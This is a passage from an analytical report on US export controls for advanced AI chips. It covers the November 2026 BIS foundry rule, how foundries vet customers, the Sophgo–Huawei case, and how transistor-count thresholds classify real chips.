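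The confusion extended beyond foundries. The Diffusion Rule had also rewritten or confirmed some older restrictions, and Morrison Foerster says it remained unclear whether those parts still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that selling advanced AI chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent requires a license wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

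The best evidence that BIS still considered the foundry rule itself to be in effect is a short regulation from April 2026, since the agency would have had little reason to extend a deadline in a note it considered defunct. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended Note 1 to move a deadline for designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. BIS explained that companies needed more time to apply for approved status and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

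Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, asked for confirmation in August 2026 that the foundry rule still applied. BIS answered in November by tightening the presumption. The process was unusual because, according to the announcement from BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

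### What the November 2026 rule changed for foundries

Most of the November rule concerns data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Its summary describes the foundry provisions in a few sentences. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes there that the amendments "reduce the number of pathways" for overcoming the presumption when the designer is in a destination that needs a license for advanced AI chips. (The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI".)

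National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that designers with certain national ties can no longer use the two routes that depend on a transistor count, one through the foundry and one through an approved packaging company. The restriction covers ties to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are US lists of countries that raise concerns about national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. BIS added the five named countries because it considers the risk of diversion through them too high. These designers generally need approved or authorized status instead.

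A design company is tied to one of these countries if it is located there or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a foundry has to check both. The restriction covers a German subsidiary of a Chinese group because of its parent. It also covers a Singapore design house whose parent is in an unlisted country, even if nobody in China has any interest in the company, because Singapore is itself a listed location.

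The rule also amends section 744.23 of the export regulations to require a license when a foundry or packaging company sends a 3A090.a chip made at an advanced node to any destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. This closes the gap left by the end of the Diffusion Rule. For example, if a designer without either status orders a data-center accelerator for delivery in Germany, the foundry needs a license because of who designed the chip, even though Germany is not a restricted destination. On a natural reading, the requirement also covers a small chip if the foundry cannot overcome the presumption that it is a 3A090.a chip.

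This makes authorized status much more valuable, but the status is temporary. BIS gives it to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in countries that the US treats as export-control partners, if they agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. From the end of 2026, a designer must also have applied for full approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it applies. A European startup that applies on 31 December 2026 would lose the status around the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved the startup by then. Its foundry would then need a license to ship any accelerator for that startup, whatever the destination.

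BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule, along with the country tiers and several license exceptions. It kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which allows companies outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau to receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them. Foundries use packaging and testing companies in several countries, and without the exception, a shipment of Nvidia dies from one plant to another could need its own license. According to National Law Review, the exception remains available in some circumstances even for the five newly restricted countries.

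BIS let shipments already on their way on 19 November finish under the old rules until 19 December. This transition did not cover wafers still in the factory, where an advanced wafer typically spends months.

An existing restriction requires a license for advanced chips shipped "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the preamble, BIS also asserts that this restriction has always covered direct and indirect purchases on behalf of such a company. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS invites companies that read the words more narrowly to disclose their violations. If BIS is right, an order from a front company outside China already required a license whenever the real buyer was Chinese. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data-center deals significant but contestable.

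### Whether every 16/14-nanometer chip is presumed controlled

Press accounts disagree about which chips the presumption covers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* described a rule that now covers all chips from these nodes, including those with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) described a narrower rule. It quoted the regulation's phrase "any logic integrated circuit produced using" the 16/14-nanometer node or below, but added in its own words that the chip must also meet transistor-count criteria.

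The presumption is better read broadly, as covering small chips too. Under the 2025 rule, a chip's node triggers the presumption, and its transistor count matters only for overcoming it. BIS wrote at the time that an approved packaging company's attestation of the count could be used "to overcome the presumption". It would not have needed to say this if the presumption excluded small chips.

Each account describes a different group of designers. A low transistor count still clears a German designer's chip, much as The Vanguard USA put it. The count no longer helps a Chinese or Malaysian designer without the right status, as Tom's Hardware described. The reported holds on phone chips fit this explanation. Many phone processors have fewer than 30 billion transistors, and foundries would have had little reason to stop them if a low count still cleared chips for Chinese customers.

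The presumption dates from January 2025. Tom's Hardware wrongly presented it as new, writing that earlier US controls had covered only high-performance AI chips. That was true of the thresholds, but foundries already had to presume that every advanced logic chip was controlled unless it was cleared. Few people outside the industry noticed while the usual way of clearing chips was still available.

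### Shipments on hold

On the day the new rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had told affected customers that some deliveries would stop while they applied for US licenses. Faisal (2026), relaying the report in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, wrote that the paused deliveries included smartphone and car chips. Nikkei Asia separately reported that TSMC had put shipments to several designers on hold, not all of them Chinese.

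TSMC may have held a non-Chinese designer's order only because it was still checking the customer. The foundry suddenly had to know the location and ultimate parent of each customer at these nodes, and it had a strong incentive to stop any order it was unsure about. A designer in Singapore or Malaysia would also have lost the transistor-count routes immediately. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the change would delay many chip developers worldwide and hit young companies in Asia hard.

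These reports came from unnamed sources, and The Vanguard USA noted that TSMC had not confirmed the holds. There is good reason to believe that the rule interrupted deliveries of ordinary chips in its first week, but the public accounts do not give the number of shipments or how long TSMC and Samsung held them, so there is no basis for estimating the cost. The number of licenses BIS grants, and how quickly it grants them, will be more informative, since a pause of some weeks would affect a phone maker very differently from a lasting refusal.

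South Korean companies also expected to lose business. Two days before the rule took effect, the Korean technology newspaper ETNews reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) that the US had sharply narrowed the approved-packager route, which it called a fast track that chip companies had used for orders from designers in third countries. The newspaper warned that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms. Six of the 24 companies on BIS's original approved list are Korean. Their attestations are still valid for German or Japanese designers, but not for the Chinese designers who needed them most.

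### Industry's objections and the government's reasons

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group of the US chip industry, filed comments on the foundry rule on 14 March 2025, the last day of the comment period. SIA (2025) also covers the related controls on chip manufacturing and advanced computing. BIS kept the presumption afterwards, and its main concession to the practical difficulties was the later deadline for designers. Companies can comment on the November 2026 rule until 19 January 2027. Objections since its release have come largely from law firms, unnamed industry sources and the trade press.

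The most common objection is that the presumption now stops chips that have nothing to do with AI training, and the XRING O1 shows that this is true. In 2025 BIS had a good answer, because it wanted criteria that someone in the supply chain could verify, and the transistor count let foundries release most small chips. BIS has since closed the transistor-count route for some designers, which removed the safeguard that had made a blunt presumption tolerable.

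The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reason for the change is that it gives the US government "critical oversight" over companies from certain countries that seek to use advanced chip production in third countries. That reason does not depend on the chips' performance, so if oversight is the aim, showing that a phone chip is harmless does not answer the argument. The disagreement is over whether Washington should decide case by case which advanced chips Chinese companies may order from foundries abroad, and critics and defenders would do better to argue about that than about transistor counts.

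A narrower defense of the rules is that attestations are weak. An approved packaging company can count dies and memory stacks, but the number it attests to is only as reliable as its information about each die. ETNews understood the rules' purpose as blocking Chinese companies that obtain advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Previously, a shell company could order a chip in Malaysia in its own name and needed only an acceptable count. Now it needs BIS to approve it as a designer, which requires disclosing its ownership and record to the US government.

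The rules burden startups because BIS, when deciding which designers to approve, considers, among other things, whether the company has a long history of buying advanced chips. A new firm in Singapore or Brazil has no such history, even if it is honest. To a foundry, a real startup can look like a shell company, since both are small and new and order more than their size would suggest. BIS has chosen to make startups bear the burden of that resemblance. Fast approvals would reduce the burden, but BIS needed more time in April 2026, which is not encouraging.

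Designers in some friendly countries also have a complaint. Holland & Knight points out that companies headquartered in Israel cannot become authorized, because Israel is in neither of the two country groups that qualify. An Israeli company that designs a 3A090.a chip must already have approved status, or its foundry needs a license for every destination. In 2025 BIS defended its choice of countries by saying that their governments belong to multilateral export-control regimes, control key items or have other reasons to ensure compliance. Israel applies many of the same controls but is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main regime for dual-use goods. BIS did not suggest in that defense that Israeli designers are especially likely to lie about their chips.

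One possible drawback of the controls is that Chinese designers who cannot use TSMC or Samsung will turn to SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, and give it more money and experience at advanced nodes. The added orders could also reduce China's output of AI processors for a while, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors too and has limited advanced capacity, so each wafer it uses for phone chips is one it cannot use for accelerators. Which effect is larger depends on how fast SMIC can expand and how many licenses BIS grants to foundries outside China.

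## Checking who the customer is

To apply the November 2026 rule, a foundry has to know where a designer and its ultimate parent are based. To comply with the restrictions on Huawei and other listed companies, it also has to know whether someone else is behind the order. The foundry starts with a company name, an address and a contact who wants to buy wafers, and has to find out who owns the company and who will end up with the chips.

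### The steps of an identity check

Suppose a design company in Singapore asks a foundry to make an AI chip. The foundry first confirms that the company exists by comparing its registration number, directors and address with the public register. BIS wrote a vetting form for foundries as part of the 2025 rule, and its first questions are meant to identify companies that exist only on paper. They cover, for example, whether the company lacks a website, uses an email address without its own domain name, or claims to be large when its filings show only a few employees. These questions catch careless fraud, but anyone who can pay for a domain name, a phone line and a small office can pass most of them.

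Next, the foundry has to find out where the company really works. The form compares the physical address with the apparent location of the website's server, which is weak evidence because many companies rent servers abroad. Foundries often have better evidence in their login records, because a customer's engineers log in to the foundry's systems to download the design kit. The foundry can see whether a "Singapore" design team connects mostly from Shenzhen, unless the team hides its location.

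The foundry then follows the chain of ownership to the top, because exporters cannot rely only on the recipient's physical location, as National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) points out. The chain can be hard to follow. Singapore's register lists shareholders, but if the main shareholder is a British Virgin Islands holding company, the public register there does not name its owners. The foundry has to ask the customer, who may name a nominee as the owner, meaning a person who holds shares for someone else under a private agreement.

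Control is harder to establish than ownership. A lender, a dominant buyer or a party with the right to appoint directors can direct a company without owning any shares, and that control need not appear in any register.

Once the foundry has these names, it compares them with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other US lists of restricted parties. The form also covers matching addresses, and managers or technical leaders who work for a listed organization. Spelling differences cause many missed matches. A Chinese company registers its name in Chinese characters and can use any English name, so a foundry should also search for the characters and the 18-character registration code. Even a perfect search finds only companies that the US government has already identified.

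Finally, the foundry asks what the chip is for and who will use it. A designer may not have any buyers yet at tape-out, so the foundry often has to accept a plan. Invoices, payments and delivery addresses provide better evidence during production. The form's warning signs include a freight company as the final destination, a customer who pays more than the market price, and money from a third country with no other part in the deal. A foundry that checks a customer only when it opens the account will miss these signs.

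### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" is always the worrying answer. The foundry must write down how it resolved each one. A "yes" it cannot resolve counts as a red flag, and the foundry must investigate further before it goes ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the questions as best practices and says they are not a complete list of the checks a foundry must make.

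The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report on each authorized designer for which it makes 3A090.a chips. The report lists the designer's name, address and contact person, and the product names, model numbers and quantities sold in the quarter. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025. BIS can use the reports to compare a designer's orders at different foundries, which no single foundry can do.

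BIS expected the new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission. That is enough time to fill in a form from records the foundry already has, but not to investigate a company.

The reporting duty is also oddly limited to authorized designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or in countries that BIS considers low-risk. In 2025, a foundry that cleared a Chinese designer's chip by counting transistors did not have to send BIS the form for that designer. If the rule had existed in 2023, TSMC would not have had to complete the form for Sophgo, which could not have been authorized because it is a Chinese company.

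### Who can become an approved or authorized designer

The two statuses that let a foundry rely on a designer's own statement differ in who does the checking:

| | Authorized designer | Approved designer |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Taiwan, or a country in US Country Groups A:1 or A:5 | Anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |
| Ultimate parent | Not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | The same |
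| Who checks | The foundry, by applying the criteria | A committee of US agencies |
| What the designer supplies | Information for the foundry's reports to BIS, plus an application for approval after 31 December 2026 | Details of its ownership, chips and record-keeping, and consent to inspections |
| How long it lasts | After 31 December 2026, 180 days from the application | Until BIS changes or revokes it |

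An authorized designer also cannot be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets a rejected company apply again, but the 2025 text does not explain whether a second application would start a new 180-day period.

Approval involves a much closer check of the customer. The applicant lists its subsidiaries and joint ventures, any ties to governments or military organizations, and the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance and intended uses. It also agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. The committee considers the applicant's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its home country's export controls. The applicant has to report any material change, including a change of control. A front company with no engineers might produce convincing documents, but it would have trouble passing an inspection.

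The November 2026 rule made these statuses more important but, according to the law firms' summaries, did not change which countries' companies can be authorized. Israeli designers, for example, still cannot become authorized, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without approval.

Israeli designers of small chips may have a problem too. The National Law Review summary says that designers in Country Group D:4, the US list of countries that raise missile-technology concerns, can no longer rely on a transistor count. Israel is in that group. An earlier BIS license requirement for less powerful chips exempted Country Group A:6, which also includes Israel. The summary mentions no such exemption for designers, so an Israeli company would need to check the regulation itself.

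### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a restriction on a listed company did not automatically apply to its subsidiaries if they were separate legal entities. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary under another name, and a search of the list would not find it. BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more.

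National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the stakes of different listed parties add up, so the rule covers a company if two listed parties own 30 and 20 percent of it. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If Huawei owned half of a holding company that owned half of a chip designer, the rule would cover the holding company and therefore the designer, although Huawei's economic interest in the designer would be only 25 percent. If Huawei instead owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the designer, the rule would cover neither company, even though Huawei's interest in the designer would be 49 percent.

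A company owned jointly by several listed parties inherits the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). This matters to foundries outside the United States because the rules that cover their chips apply only to some listed parties. A chip designer owned 5 percent by Huawei and 45 percent by another listed company would face the same restrictions as Huawei.

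The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it, effective 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS published an extension through 10 January 2027 to match a two-month extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS left the rule unchanged and that its requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

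Lawyers disagree about what a foundry must do during the suspension. The rule came with Red Flag 29, which requires an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, to find out or apply for a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that this duty still applies. Mondaq presents it as a feature of the suspended rule, which would suggest that it does not. A foundry already checking shareholders for the November rule loses little by following the stricter reading.

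The 50 percent threshold is easy to apply and easy to avoid. National Law Review notes that the rule does not automatically cover a company in which listed parties own less than half, even if they control it through board seats or management rights. On the public evidence, the rule also would not have caught Sophgo, since press accounts describe an arrangement between two separate companies and do not report that Huawei owned any of Sophgo.

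### What TSMC checks, and what a form leaves out

TSMC said publicly in November 2026 that it was aware of the new rules and would comply with regulations where applicable. Its internal checks appear to go further. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes TSMC guidance on checking customers' locations, parents, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, as well as orders that come through intermediaries. The presumption depends only on the designer's status, location and ultimate parent, so major shareholders and shipping routes are additional checks. But BIS requires "robust due diligence" of foreign foundries in the rule's summary, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, and TSMC may see these checks as the way to meet that requirement.

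The report also describes a simpler policy that reduces the need to judge customers. Chinese designers will mostly have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Misidentifying a customer does much less harm on those processes, because a chip made on them cannot come close to a modern accelerator's performance for its size and power.

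TSMC has also turned customers away on suspicion, reportedly including the Singapore company PowerAIR. Foundries do not publish how many orders they refuse or how often a refused customer turns out to be innocent, so outsiders cannot tell how well the checks work.

A foundry can also use evidence that the customer cannot simply write on a form:

- **Staff.** A large accelerator typically takes a team of hundreds of engineers several years. The foundry's own engineers talk to the design team for months before tape-out and can tell whether its members understand the chip. A team that cannot explain why a block is where it is, or has to ask someone outside the company, may not have designed it.
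- **Earlier products.** Designers usually build up to a very large die through smaller ones and often order test chips first. The foundry has its own record of what the customer has made there.
- **Software.** An accelerator is useless without a compiler and drivers. The foundry can ask for a demonstration on early samples, with the customer's own software running a known neural network.
- **Volume.** The foundry knows how many dies it is shipping and can ask who is buying the finished products, who is packaging them and where the memory comes from.

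These checks take time and annoy honest customers, who may not want to tell a foundry about their own buyers. But the number of checks is manageable because only a small share of TSMC's customers order large dies at advanced nodes. The masks for an advanced chip cost millions of dollars, so a few days of an investigator's time would add little to the cost of a new design.

### The Sophgo order, check by check

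The table applies each check to Sophgo's order as it would have looked to TSMC in 2023, assuming that press reports about the order are right:

| Check | What TSMC could have found | Reason for a question? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | A real company with products and a website | No |
| Location and parent | Openly Chinese | Yes, about the chip's performance |
| Ownership | Ties to Bitmain, but no reported Huawei stake | No |
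| Screening lists | No match until January 2025 | No |
| Stated use | An AI chip from a company that sold AI chips | No |
| Staff | Unknown | Possibly |
| Earlier products | Much less powerful AI chips | Yes |
| Software | Tools written for Sophgo's own chips | Yes, if TSMC had asked for a demonstration |
| Volume | Perhaps millions of large dies | Yes |
| Packaging and memory | Unknown, but the die needed both | Yes, if TSMC had asked |

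By checking documents, TSMC would have learned only that Sophgo was Chinese. That was a reason to ask about the die's total processing performance (TPP), but it did not indicate a link to Huawei.

Sophgo's earlier products give a stronger signal. Its BM1684X, an AI chip for tasks such as video analysis, performs 32 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 32 × 8 = 256. The die in Huawei's processors has an estimated TPP of 6,240, about 24 times as much. Companies do make jumps like this, and in 2023 many Chinese chip firms wanted to build processors for large language models. Still, TSMC could have asked who had designed the new chip and why it was so different from the BM1684X.

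Asking Sophgo to demonstrate its software on the chip might have shown whether Huawei had designed it. Sophgo publishes its own compiler for its AI chips, but a die designed by Huawei would presumably run Huawei's instructions. To pass the test, Sophgo would have needed software and probably engineers from Huawei, and TSMC's staff could have compared the result with what they knew of the original Ascend 910. An unfamiliar compiler would not have been proof by itself, though, because a new architecture can need new software.

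Order volume was the most useful signal because neither company could have hidden it from TSMC. If Lennart Heim's estimate of nearly three million dies is right, and each die went into its own processor, Sophgo would have needed buyers for about 375,000 eight-processor servers. Huawei was thought to be selling a little over half a million AI processors in 2024. A supplier several times that size would have had well-known customers, and its memory purchases alone would have attracted attention.

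TSMC would not have seen all of this at first. Customers order wafers in batches, so the early orders could have looked like an ambitious product launch. Bitmain had bought large numbers of wafers from TSMC for cryptocurrency mining chips, so a big order from a related company may have seemed normal. The volume check therefore works only if the foundry repeats it as orders grow. Repeated checks might have limited the number of dies that reached Huawei without preventing the first shipments.

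### Why a front company can pass

A working company that agrees to order chips for someone else is harder to detect than a shell company, which has to invent a business and can be caught on any invented detail. The working company's registration, office, staff and owners are all real, so it can answer most of the questions truthfully. It has to lie only about who designed the chip and who will receive it, and the foundry has no public record to check those answers against. No document that a foundry normally collects could have shown whether Sophgo's denial was true.

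The form's questions about the order's size and destination are the most useful against a front company. A careful front can weaken even those by splitting the order between two designers or foundries, or by sending the dies to a packaging company that appears to be working for it. BIS could notice some of this from the quarterly reports, but those reports cover only authorized designers.

The November 2026 rule makes it much harder to use a Chinese, Singaporean or Malaysian company as a front, but does less to prevent the use of one in Taiwan or Germany. A small Taiwanese or German design firm with money problems could qualify as authorized, and the foundry could then accept its datasheet without counting transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged in 2025 that companies in these places are generally less likely to misstate what their chips do. That may well be true on average,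 but someone who wants a front will look for a company that would. From January 2027, such firms will also have to apply for approval and accept possible inspections, which should discourage some of them.

The reports may not expose a firm that lies about performance either. Under the 2025 text, they cover chips that are in 3A090.a or that the foundry must presume to be. The text is unclear about whether they must also include a chip that the designer's own datasheet places outside 3A090.a. If not, a designer that understated its chip's performance would also hide the order from BIS.

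Another weakness is that BIS defined foundries and packaging companies in 2025 but added no definition of an integrated circuit designer, although the whole system depends on knowing who that is. If a design-service company draws the layout from a client's netlist, either of them could claim to be the designer. Before accepting anyone's datasheet, a foundry that wants to avoid being misled should ask who wrote the original source code, who owns it and who paid for the work.

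## Judging a chip by transistor count, memory and packaging

If a foundry cannot rely on the designer's statement, it has to judge the chip by what it can measure. The 2025 rule uses process node, die area, transistor count and the presence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), all of which a foundry can determine without knowing what the circuit does.

These features help indicate performance because a chip that does more arithmetic at once needs more multipliers and more memory to supply them with data, and both are made of transistors. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area. Transistor count is only loosely related to performance, though, because most transistors in a laptop or phone chip do something other than multiply.

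### How the rule counts transistors

The rule sets its limit on the "aggregated approximated transistor count" of the finished package. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it in two steps:

Approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the node × die area

Aggregated approximated transistor count = the sum over all advanced logic dies in the package

"Advanced" here means the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or any process with non-planar transistors. Memory dies and logic dies from older processes do not count toward the sum.

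The transistor density of a process node is the number of transistors "that can be fabricated per square millimeter" on it. Multiplying the density by the die area gives an estimate of the transistor count, which BIS says may be much higher than the true number. If the estimate is below the limit, the foundry can stop there. For borderline cases, it may run standard verification tools on the layout file and count the transistors, including passive ones that do no switching.

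The rule does not list densities, so a foundry or packaging company has to supply its own. Published estimates usually follow a formula described by WikiChip, an online reference on chips. It averages the densities of two standard cells, with a weight of 60 percent for a small logic gate with four transistors and 40 percent for a large storage cell called a scan flip-flop. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* assumes 32 transistors for the flip-flop. It expresses the width of each cell in gate pitches, a gate pitch being the distance from one transistor gate to the next. On TSMC's standard 7-nanometer process, N7, the logic gate is 4 pitches wide and the flip-flop 20. The pitch is 57 nanometers and the cells are 240 nanometers high, so the calculation is:

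- Logic gate: 4 × 57 × 240 = 54,720 square nanometers for 4 transistors, or about 73 million per square millimeter.
- Flip-flop: 20 × 57 × 240 = 273,600 square nanometers for 32 transistors, or about 117 million per square millimeter.
- Weighted average: 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 117, or about 91 million per square millimeter.

Outsiders can badly misjudge a process's theoretical transistor density. SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* calculated that Apple's A14 phone chip, with 11.8 billion transistors on 88 square millimeters, reached only 78 percent of the theoretical density of TSMC's 5-nanometer process. That implies a theoretical density of about 172 million transistors per square millimeter. Angstronomics reported a pitch of 51 nanometers and a cell height of 210 nanometers, which give a theoretical density of 138 million, and by that figure the A14 reached 97 percent.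 The foundry knows the dimensions of its own cells, but a packaging company has to ask for them.

The density determines how large a single die can be before its area estimate reaches 30 billion, the rule's basic limit:

| Process | Estimated density (million per mm²) | Largest die below 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 29 to 33 | Any die a current machine can print |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² |
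| 5 nm | 138 | 217 mm² |
| 3 nm | about 216 | 139 mm² |

Xiaomi's 3-nanometer phone processor, the XRING O1, has an area of about 109 square millimeters. At 216 million transistors per square millimeter, that gives an estimate of about 23.5 billion transistors, almost a quarter more than the 19 billion Xiaomi reports. The estimate is still low enough for the foundry to clear the chip without opening the layout file.

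At 16 and 14 nanometers, a package with one logic die always falls under the limit, because even the largest printable die, at 858 square millimeters, would have an area-based estimate of at most about 28 billion transistors.

The area estimate can also be too low for a die that consists largely of memory. WikiChip notes that the density formula leaves out on-chip memory, whose cells are packed more tightly than logic. TSMC's smallest 7-nanometer memory cell holds six transistors in 0.027 square micrometers, or about 222 million per square millimeter, more than twice the density of the logic cells. BIS writes that a foundry "can be confident" about a die whose estimate is below the limit, but that is safe only if the foundry uses a density that allows for memory.

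Layout counts tend to exceed the number a designer advertises because the layout often splits one large transistor into several parallel ones. Intel gave two figures for one of its 2011 processors, 995 million transistors in the circuit diagram and 1.16 billion in the layout, a difference of 17 percent. At that ratio, a designer who relies on the circuit diagram could expect a 27-billion-transistor chip to pass and then find that the foundry counts more than 31 billion.

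### The limits, and two errors in the text

The limit is 30 billion transistors for any package. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

The rule does not mention 2028. Under a literal reading, a foundry could ship a 33-billion-transistor chip without HBM in December 2027, could not ship it in January 2028, and could ship it again in January 2029. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to cover both 2027 and 2028. The gap matters to anyone planning a chip now, because a new design can take two years or more to reach volume production.

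The other error is more confusing. BIS says in the preamble that a foundry must presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count exceeds the limit, but the corresponding paragraph of the regulation, Note 1.d, says "below". Read alone, Note 1.d would make foundries presume that small chips are data-center chips, which contradicts the paragraphs before it. If BIS kept that wording in November 2026, that might explain why Tom's Hardware understood the new rule to mean that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is not trusted.

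The higher limits presumably allow for growth in ordinary chips' transistor counts. Apple's basic laptop processor gained about 3 billion transistors a year, going from 16 billion in 2020 (the M1) to 28 billion in 2024 (the M4). At that pace, a basic laptop chip would have about 37 billion in 2027 and over 40 billion in 2029. The limits rise more slowly, so more consumer chips would exceed them over time.

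### The arithmetic for Huawei's compute die

Sources disagree about which die TSMC made for Sophgo. In October 2024, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made Ascend 910B. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, said the die was the original Ascend 910 design. The original's compute die measures 14.6 by 31.25 millimeters, or 456 square millimeters, according to the Huawei news site Huawei Central. The later 910B's die is larger, at a "believed" 665 square millimeters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's quad-chiplet rival for Nvidia's Rubin AI GPUs could use packaging tech*.

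I think the larger die is more likely. Analysts credit each die in the Ascend 910C with about 390 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while Huawei gave 256 trillion for the original 910. TSMC has said that the die in the 910C is the one TechInsights examined in 2024. But the 390 trillion figure is an estimate, so both areas are worth calculating.

Nvidia's A100, an accelerator that TSMC makes on its 7-nanometer process, is a realistic example of transistor density. It has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters, or about 65.6 million per square millimeter.

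| Compute die | Area | Count at the A100's density | Area estimate at 91 million per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ascend 910 | 456 mm² | 29.9 billion | 41.5 billion |
| Ascend 910B | 665 mm² | 43.6 billion | 60.5 billion |

The larger die has more than 30 billion transistors by either calculation. If the 2025 rule had been in force, no foundry or packaging company could honestly have cleared it.

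The smaller die is a borderline case. A foundry that used the area estimate would have refused to clear it, and one that counted from the layout might have found slightly more or fewer than 30 billion transistors. Graphcore's 2020 accelerator, also a 7-nanometer TSMC chip, reached 72 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, the smaller die would have about 33 billion. The input-output die in the same package would add to the total if Huawei had it made at 16 nanometers or below. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* confirms that the original compute die is also from N7+, a denser version of the process. By Huawei's own performance figure, this die has a total processing performance (TPP) of 256 × 16 = 4,096 and a performance density of about 9, so 3A090.a covers it if it is sold for data centers.

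The older warning sign, Red Flag 19, would have been less useful because, at the A100's density, a package with one of Huawei's larger dies would have had fewer than the 50 billion transistors needed to trigger it.

### Real chips that the count gets wrong

The next table shows how some well-known chips would be treated if their designers had neither approved nor authorized status and the outcome depended only on transistor count. Most of these designers do have one of these statuses, so the table tests the method and does not describe their actual shipments.

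| Chip | Transistors | HBM | TPP | Meets a 3A090.a threshold? | Result of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi XRING O1 (phone) | 19 billion | No | a few hundred | No | Cleared |
| Apple M1 Max (laptop) | 57 billion | No | about 500 | No | Presumed controlled |
| Nvidia H100 (accelerator) | 80 billion | Yes | about 15,800 | Yes | Presumed controlled |
| Google TPU v4 (accelerator) | 22 billion | Yes | 4,400 | Yes | Cleared if counted from the layout |
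| Groq's first chip (accelerator) | 26.8 billion | No | about 6,000 | Yes | Cleared |

Apple's M1 Max, introduced in 2021, is the clearest false alarm. Its graphics unit performs 10.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 10.4 × 32 = 333. The neural engine performs another 11 trillion operations per second, which adds 176 if they are 16-bit operations. The processor cores add a little more. The chip has nearly twice the permitted number of transistors, but its total TPP is less than half of 1,600, the lowest at which 3A090.a can apply. Apple used the transistors for graphics, processor cores, video circuits and large on-chip memories.

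Groq, a US company, designed its first chip to run trained AI models quickly. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14-nanometer process, with 26.8 billion transistors on a 725-square-millimeter die. The chip uses no HBM and keeps its data in 230 megabytes of on-die memory. Groq lists speeds of up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second. These give a TPP of 6,000 (750 × 8) and about 3,000 (188 × 16), and the higher one counts under the rule.

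The hardware supports that number. The chip has 409,600 8-bit multipliers and runs at 900 megahertz, so it can perform about 369 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. Multiplying 369 by 2 and by the operation length of 8 bits gives about 5,900, well above the threshold of 4,800.

The area estimate for Groq's chip is lower than its true transistor count. A published estimate for this process is about 31 million transistors per square millimeter, which gives 22.5 billion for the chip's 725 square millimeters. The chip has over 4 billion more because its memory cells pack about 11 billion transistors into a small area. The same design enlarged to the size limit of 858 square millimeters would have almost 32 billion transistors, but its area estimate would be below 27 billion. A foundry that used the estimate could clear the chip, and the rule would not require a closer look.

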